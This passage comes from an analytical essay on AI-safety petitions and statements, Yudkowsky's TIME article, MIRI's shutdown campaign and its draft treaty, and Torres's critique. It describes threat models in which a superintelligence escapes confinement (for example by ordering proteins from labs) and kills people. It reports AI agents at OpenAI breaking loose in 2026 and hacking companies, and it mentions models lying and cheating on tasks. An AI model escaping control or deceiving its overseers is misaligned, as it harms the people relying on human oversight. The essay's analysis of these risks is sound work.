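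Elon Musk's signature is poor evidence of the opposite. Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, and Globaia dates the company from then. But he had registered it in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member who had co-founded a competing AI company, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk's signing. Musk's foundation had also been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Perhaps Musk was frightened of AI, as he had been saying for a decade, or wanted the leaders to wait while he caught up, or both. On the conduct claim, founding a frontier lab is much stronger evidence than signing a letter against frontier training.

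### Why the early signatories signed

Most signatories never publicly explained why they signed. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students writing a paper for a spring course on applying data science and AI, asked some of them for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, who seemed more likely to open a message from an MIT student. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and others filled in one of two web forms. The group included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives, and the interviewees came from five continents.

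Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody on the list expected one. They were more divided on whether a pause would be good. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit", and an anonymous respondent struggled to think of a new technology in history that people wouldn't have adopted better with a six-month delay. But more than a few considered a pause unrealistic or the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

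They signed anyway because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted someone to hear that. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, was content to draw public attention to the risks even if the moratorium never happened.

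Fear of extinction motivated only a few respondents. Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. James Koppel, a programming researcher, was an exception. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Most respondents brought up lost jobs. Others talked about propaganda, phishing emails, people growing attached to chatbots, AI weapons, and a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Their hopes for AI included fusion energy, cancer cures, drug discovery, better access to education, and understanding how minds work. None of the hopes quoted in the paper involves uploading a brain or settling the galaxy, though the students did not ask about either.

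The paper has serious weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. It was not peer reviewed and had, in their words, an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". The 37 contributions amount to about one for every 860 names on the institute's page. Nearly three-quarters of the people they emailed never answered, and those people's views could easily reverse the result. For example, if 30 of the 37 contributors did not fear an apocalypse but two-thirds of the 106 people who never answered did, then most of the 143 people emailed feared one.

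The two forms also had no direct question about extinction, so the finding depends on conversations and on what people chose to write. Nearly all the conversations took place in late April and May, when critics had been mocking the letter as science fiction for weeks, and some signatories may have played down fears that had become embarrassing. The paper is decent evidence that a varied group of academics signed for varied reasons, but it can't establish how common each reason was.

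It is also a study of signatories, and few of the people it quotes were safety researchers. A psychiatry professor's view of the pause is not much help in learning what safety researchers believed in 2023.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote began by citing a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that large language models stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them, absorb the prejudices in their training text and use a great deal of energy. The institute cited the paper to support its claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The four researchers were displeased with the citation, as their paper was largely a warning against mistaking fluent text for intelligence.

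They replied on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the institute a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. According to The Servitor's *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype*, they described longtermism as a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI does now. They wanted regulation that made companies open about their systems, held them accountable and stopped them exploiting workers.

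Before publishing the Truthdig article on TESCREAL, Torres argued in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them and companies had started building it, and "then suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". This is a fair, if unkind, summary of how DeepMind and OpenAI got their first funding.

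Considerable evidence supports the reply as a description of the institute, including Tallinn's investments and the letter's references. The letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which discusses at length how AI might help life spread through the cosmos. But the reply doesn't fit most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec quote. Winfield was angry that Kenyan content moderators review traumatic material for low pay and with no psychological support. Perilli objected to the whole world using software shaped by a few young white men from top universities. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected that civil engineers don't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out. Gebru and Torres made a similar engineering argument against AGI a year later. These signatories shared many of the critics' worries and signed the letter because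 of them.

The four authors may have suspected this, because they wrote that they were "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed. They complained partly that decent people had lent their names to somebody else's priorities, and the interviews support them. Newspaper readers saw that more than a thousand experts had signed a warning about losing control of civilisation. They could not have known that Vardi disagreed with nearly every line of it, or that other signatories were mainly worried about jobs and phishing. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that by taking questionable ideas for granted the letter asserted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Whether or not it did, the letter made expert fear of superhuman AI look more widespread than it probably was.

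The institute denied neglecting present harm. Its FAQs describe discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as deeply concerning, and cite its support for the EU's AI Act. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI and a system of independent audits, which most AI ethics researchers could have supported.

Bender's other objection, as summarised in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, was that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem much more powerful than they are. This is the effect claim, which interviews with signatories can't test. Reiner believed the letter had slowed the companies down a little. Perilli thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would ignore it. Neither had evidence about what was happening inside the labs, but no frontier lab announced the pause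 the letter asked for.

### The one sentence that lab leaders did sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which asks the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The roughly 350 initial signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI, which Musk had not yet publicly announced. The center checked each signatory by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

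Many of the industry figures who had stayed away from the first letter signed this one, as Meyer (2023) noted at the time. Unlike the first letter, it called for no action from them, so they could start training larger models without breaking any promise. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. He thought many people in AI were privately worried, but that even others in the field wrongly believed only a handful were.

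Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought hard about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because people such as LeCun were saying there was nothing to worry about, and he wanted credible scientists on record that a catastrophe was possible. He said it worked, because after that nobody could dismiss the subject as not worth discussing.

Critics saw more of the same hype. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that the industry talks about the end of the world while its products do this damage. The two lists of signatories support their case. The chief executives of three frontier labs signed the text that required nothing of them but not the pause letter, which would have stopped their next training run. This is the pattern one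 would expect from Müller and Spielkamp's argument that distant risks never threaten profits.

Hassabis's explanation is also consistent with signing the second text and refusing the first, since a person could believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a pause would fail. To tell a cynical lab leader from a sincere one, it helps to look at how each responded when someone proposed a form of restraint that met the practical objections. Hassabis's position changed in July 2026, when he proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, Semafor reported. That same month, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a letter about pacing development.

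The statement is nearly useless as a test of the goal claim, because people with opposite hopes for humanity signed it. Amodei and Barto signed, and so did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose 2003 book *Enough* argues against genetically engineering children and against the ambition to move beyond human nature. The signatories shared a belief that AI might cause human extinction and the very ordinary moral view that this would be bad.

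### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". An early copy of the page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The latest count on the institute's site is 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total.

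The first signatories came from different professions and political camps. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, along with Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. None of the chief executives who signed in May 2023 is among the people Hardin names.

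The prohibition is conditional, though newspapers called it a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement that companies show adequate safety first. It would shut down one kind of AI work but leave companies free to build tools for medicine or energy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who signed, titled his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

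The signatories' comments on superintelligence differ widely. Bengio talked about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", as if humanity would, and perhaps should, build it. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to reach for it. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Bengio's comment is compatible with the goal claim, though it falls well short of asking for a posthuman future. Moore rejects the goal outright and would presumably want the prohibition to be permanent.

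The condition about public support also fits poorly with a literal reading of the bundle's arithmetic. If a safe superintelligence could bring 10^58 people into existence, the opinions of the eight billion alive today should hardly be allowed to prevent it. A strict longtermist could sign to win allies like Bannon, or because a superintelligence that the public had rejected might be less likely to turn out well. But someone drafting a text purely to protect a posthuman future would not have needed to give the public a veto. In a US poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

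### Signatures as evidence of ideology

People who signed the pause letter thought the most advanced labs were going too fast in March 2023, or at least wanted to be seen to think so. For a signer who doesn't own an AI company, that is modest evidence against the conduct claim. Signing required little, and the letter proposed a delay that a transhumanist, a trade unionist and a professor of robot ethics could all accept. Torres could therefore fairly treat the institute's letter as a position inside the movement, but not treat everyone who signed it as a member.

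Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec quote worked on something other than safety, so people who defend safety researchers make a similar mistake if they count all 31,810 signatories as safety researchers against the race. Barto's signature shows that a distinguished computer scientist was worried, but it doesn't show what the staff of an alignment institute thought.

The extinction statement has no bearing on conduct, since people running the race signed it alongside people who wanted the race to end. The superintelligence statement has more bearing, because anyone who meant it was asking the labs to give up their declared goal until they met two demanding conditions. The evidence about ultimate goals still comes from what Bengio, Fry and Moore said in their own words. Most signatories added no comment, and the text they signed doesn't cover whether they would want superintelligence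 once it had been made safe.

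## Yudkowsky's TIME article and MIRI's campaign for a worldwide shutdown

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter reached the press, TIME published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed it. He respected the people who had and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs, everywhere and with no end date.

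### Why six months was too little

The pause letter had warned about AI that could compete with people, but Yudkowsky was more worried about AI that is smarter than people. He wrote that nobody can calculate beforehand at what point a model becomes dangerous, so a lab could pass that point without noticing.

Yudkowsky expected everyone on Earth to die if anybody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, and called this "the obvious thing that would happen". His reasoning starts from how companies make modern AI. An automatic process adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the system performs well, but nobody can read a goal in those numbers or write a chosen goal into them. Yudkowsky concluded that a superhuman AI would most likely want something its makers hadn't intended, and wouldn't care whether people lived. It could kill people without hating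 them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

He also expected people to lose any fight with such an AI, and compared the conflict to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He argued that confining the AI to a computer wouldn't help for long, because commercial laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them, and an AI could use such a service to start building things in the physical world.

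Yudkowsky wrote that people could, in principle, make an AI that cares about them. But the field had taken more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause would provide a sixtieth of that time. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first failure with superintelligence. The labs' preparations did not reassure him either, because OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out alignment and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

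His institute, MIRI, has since set out the case at greater length. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest.

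The claim about wrong goals is much harder to establish, because nobody has a superintelligence to examine. Being nearly certain of extinction also requires being nearly certain that all four claims are true. Someone who gave each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 66%. That is below Yudkowsky's estimate, but it is not a reason to go ahead.

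### Airstrikes and the risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky's proposed halt would apply to governments and militaries as well as companies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the limit over the years, because better algorithms do more with the same chips. Yudkowsky was tempted to exempt AI that solves only problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it made the plan any more complicated. The United States would also have to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage.

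If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should openly treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

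Many readers took this as a call for nuclear threats. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that wouldn't stop their research. Vice pointed out that if China bombed a data centre in San Antonio, or the United States bombed one in China, the two countries would be at war. It called the idea that one nuclear superpower could convince another to stop working on AI "asinine".

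Yudkowsky rejected the nuclear reading on Twitter. He had meant that countries should be ready to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. So Vice was wrong about the threats, but its headline is fairer, since he had put preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. Vice also imagined the United States and China attacking each other, whereas in Yudkowsky's example the two countries and Britain stopped Russia. He wanted allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought unclear threats had helped start both world wars.

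When people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, he replied that every law and treaty ultimately relies on force, and that he had been honest about the force his proposal might require. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to attack a country for breaking an agreement it had never signed. The closest precedent he could offer was Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

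Effective altruists were divided in a forum discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One commenter thought it was time to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism (doing something extreme because a quick calculation favours it). Another thought Yudkowsky had merely been frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. Somebody noted that Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had not led to war, and a reader called Jason replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Another commenter found the plan reasonable for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%.

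A rough calculation supports that last comment. Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion of the eight billion people alive. If AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 7.9 billion, and preventing it would be worth even a certain nuclear war. At a 20% chance, the expected toll is 1.6 billion, and preventing it would be worth at most a one-in-three risk of war. This assumes that the strikes would remove the danger completely, which greatly favors the case for them.

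It also leaves out future generations. Anyone who counted them would accept a much higher risk of war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could have descendants. Yudkowsky's article instead appeals to concern for people already alive, above all Nina, a girl who had just lost her first tooth and who he feared would never grow up.

He did not expect governments to do what he asked. "I expect that we all die," he wrote two days after the article appeared.

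### How MIRI turned from research to campaigning

MIRI had spent most of the previous two decades studying alignment or encouraging others to. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work, and they spent two years looking for a better plan.

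Two things changed their minds about politics in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI researchers had expected, which suggested there was even less time to solve alignment. People outside the field also took the danger more seriously than the institute had expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most-visited page for a week, and a journalist asked about it at a White House press briefing. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

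In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced three priorities: making an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI more likely, explaining the danger to a broad audience, and continuing some research, which would probably matter less than the other two. Bourgon thought the policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan was even less likely to. In the same announcement, one colleague disagreed, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that in the next few years it would achieve more by persuading the labs' decision-makers than by hoping for regulation.

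That May, MIRI published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". It wanted the major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide and believed nothing less would work. The institute feared that the usual political compromises would reduce any law to something useless, so it chose to tell politicians bluntly that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. According to the strategy, many people at other organisations agreed in private but said something weaker in public.

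Until politicians supported a shutdown, MIRI asked governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development quickly if they ever decided to. It left protests to other groups. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. MIRI added in a footnote that humanity should still build superhuman AI someday, once it knows how to do so safely, so it was not asking for a permanent ban.

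MIRI's donors once paid for alignment papers, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, but their money has more recently gone to a governance team and a book, as part of MIRI's effort to stop the labs. This change is stronger evidence for the conduct claim than a name on a petition, because MIRI gave up most of the work it was known for and accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

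Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book's policy argument follows from its title, because if a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, a country gains nothing by building it first, and a ban that leaves out one capable country protects nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested making it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques, or to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In an anniversary post with the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) called the book an instant bestseller and listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio among the people who had praised it.

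### What the draft treaty would require

Two months after the book, MIRI's governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with commentary on most of them and precedents from arms control. Without assuming Yudkowsky's near-certainty, the team argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field.

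The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under them would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because most frontier development happens there, but they want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

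The central rule limits the number of calculations, or floating-point operations, that anyone may use to train a model.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

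The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would have barred a company from training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from scratch in 2025, since that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already over the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

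Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, governments would find every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a smaller hidden cluster would be too slow for a prohibited run. Spies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues concede that finding one with fewer than a hundred may be quite difficult. Inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

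The treaty would also ban some AI research, though its drafters say they are "not excited" about doing so. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using only about 4 × 10^21, which sixteen H100s could perform in three days. They would not need permission for a training run that small. The ban would therefore cover research that makes general AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it, along with research into better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

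Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview them and track where they worked, auditors would sit inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's draft as its example, notes that few people can advance frontier AI and that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. That would make interviews and whistleblowers less useful, since a secret project would need fewer people.

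A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection, and the suspect would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other. The draft lets each monitor the other with its own intelligence service, but both would do that without a treaty.

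If a country carried on, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb the facility. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty could be targets too. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The provisions on force put Yudkowsky's airstrike passage into legal form and limit when countries may attack. They have much the same weakness, because a nuclear power that never signed would have made no promise not to retaliate.

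Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could misuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near and its owners can control it. But if they can't control it, as MIRI believes, these drawbacks should be weighed against extinction instead. And if superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time with little benefit.

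The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Sustaining it that long may be harder than starting it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country. Cooperation holds as long as neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone stopped, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation is possible until about month 19. Joint safety research that both countries can verify extends this to about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32.

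The exact timing depends on the numbers Gan chose, but the pressure is real. MIRI's draft relieves only part of it, because it bans research into better chips but lets monitored factories keep making current ones.

Governments showed no sign of accepting such a treaty in 2025, and Scher and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They proposed building up to it, starting with joint declarations and shared information about chips.

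### MIRI's work in 2026

MIRI distrusts compromise but has been fairly willing to support partial measures. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, "an exciting step". *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* records that the team also offered a research fellowship for 2026.

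In June 2026 the institute introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, in an update titled *Announcing* (2026). The update also lists six new papers by the governance team for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Soares had appeared with Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, at a CNBC summit for chief executives, and Bourgon had talked about Anthropic's Mythos model on Fox News. This work addressed the audiences MIRI chose in 2024, policymakers' advisers and the general public, as well as many business leaders.

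MIRI also published a memo, last updated in October, that collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is a useful answer to people who say China would never talk. But a government can favour talks and still refuse the American inspections of its data centres that the treaty depends on.

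By their book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares had new evidence for their argument. With Sabien, they wrote that AI agents inside OpenAI had begun breaking loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. These incidents support MIRI's view that developers can't reliably control the systems they already have, but they are weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have.

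### Where MIRI and the lab leaders disagree

Lab leaders have described the danger in language similar to MIRI's. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10% to 25%. MIRI's figure is far higher, but it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods. Amodei was estimating how things will go overall, including the possibility that people solve alignment.

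Scher and colleagues say that a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, so Amodei's own estimate justifies one by their standard, despite the gap between the two numbers. An AI company's chief executive who accepts a 10% risk must therefore believe either that a halt is unachievable or that continuing carefully would reduce the risk more.

MIRI and the labs disagree much more deeply about whether anyone can solve alignment in time. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, since disbanded, to automate alignment research, and Anthropic has made the same aim a focus of its alignment work. The labs hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They add that developers can't yet stop current models from lying to users, cheating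 on tasks or obeying people who trick them into breaking their rules. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't show that the labs' plan must fail, because an unreliable assistant can still be useful if people can check its work. MIRI's case is strongest where people can't check, since nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it had the chance.

Amodei helped found Anthropic partly because he thought it mattered who built powerful AI. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the technology "can have no true owner", meaning that it would kill its makers along with everyone else. In MIRI's view, if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful company will fail much as a reckless one would, and by competing it leaves everyone less time.

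The two sides are closest on whether governments can stop everyone. Altman and Demis Hassabis have both doubted it. Yudkowsky didn't expect a treaty either, and Bourgon thought MIRI's policy efforts very unlikely to save anyone. The two sides differ over what it would take. MIRI believes that chips are scarce enough to track, and that leaders who understood the danger would act. Hassabis fears that during a long moratorium, home computers would catch up with today's data centres. MIRI's draft bans research into better chips and algorithms partly to prevent this.

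So the choice between starting a careful lab and campaigning for a treaty depends mostly on the disagreement about alignment, as the invented numbers used earlier for a lab's founder show. In that example, starting the lab cut a 30% risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, ignoring any effect on the race. Suppose a treaty campaign has a 5% chance of success, and success would remove the danger entirely. The campaign would cut the founder's 30% by only 1.5 points, so the founder starts a lab. Yudkowsky would put the risk at about 99% whoever builds the AI, so by his estimate a careful lab would not reduce it, while the same campaign would cut it by almost five points.

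Two people can both fear extinction and give a shutdown treaty the same poor odds, yet one founds an AI company and the other tries to close it, because they disagree about whether a careful company using today's methods can make superintelligence appreciably safer. If it can't, even deep pessimism about governments doesn't justify building superintelligence.

The founder's choice, by contrast, depends heavily on the odds of a treaty. Once they rise above about 8%, campaigning does more good than starting a lab, even on the founder's own figures. A sincere lab leader should therefore become keener on government action as it becomes more feasible, and Amodei has at least moved in that direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that a new essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken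 on its own. Pacing the frontier still means advancing it, which MIRI would say nobody yet knows how to do safely at any speed.

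## Whether the shutdown campaigners still want superintelligence later

Émile Torres reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month after it was published, in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 17 October 2025). Torres accused the two men of publicly asking the world not to build superintelligence while hiding that they want it as soon as somebody can control it. If Torres is right, the best-known campaign against the AI race has the same ultimate goal as the companies it is trying to stop.

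### The argument of Torres's review

Torres thinks the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out a condition, and that they really mean everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "in the near future". They worry that research into making AI more capable is advancing faster than research into making it controllable. Torres says they expect that if safety research got ahead, the first superintelligence would obey its makers and bring immortality, uploaded minds and the settlement of space. On this reading, they want to stop the labs so that safety research can catch up.

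Torres also thinks readers misunderstand the book's warnings about human extinction. Most people take "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens*. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use it to include any posthuman descendants our species might create, so *Homo sapiens* could die out and humanity, in their sense, would survive.

Torres concludes that superintelligence would end our species whether or not anyone controls it. An uncontrolled machine would kill people, and a controlled one would help posthumans replace them. Torres calls this replacement "digital eugenics" and wants a permanent ban on all efforts to build superintelligence.

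The main evidence for these views is a footnote that MIRI published in 2024 and three sets of remarks Yudkowsky made in conversation. Torres therefore has much better evidence about Yudkowsky's views than about Soares's.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Two years earlier, soon after lab leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Torres (2023) distinguished three meanings of the word in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for Salon. In terminal extinction, our species dies out for good. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

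The table applies these definitions to four cases. The paperclip maker is a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal so thoroughly that it uses up everything, including people.

| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI kills everyone and goes on making paperclips | Yes | No | Yes |
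| People create conscious posthumans, then die out | Yes | No | No |
| Posthumans and ordinary people live side by side | No | No | No |

A transhumanist and an ordinary reader would both call human extinction by a pandemic or a paperclip-making AI a catastrophe. They would disagree if people created posthumans and then died out, an outcome some transhumanists would welcome. Some influential people seem relaxed about that prospect. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a New York Times interview in which Peter Thiel, an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure.

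In Truthdig, Torres drops normative extinction and writes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, which now means dying out without posthuman descendants. But by the 2023 definitions, an AI that killed everyone would be a successor, so someone who cared only about final extinction would have no reason to fear it. Yudkowsky obviously fears it, so the 2023 scheme describes him better, as someone who dreads successors without value. Torres quotes a phrase from the book that supports this, about humanity being "replaced by something bleak".

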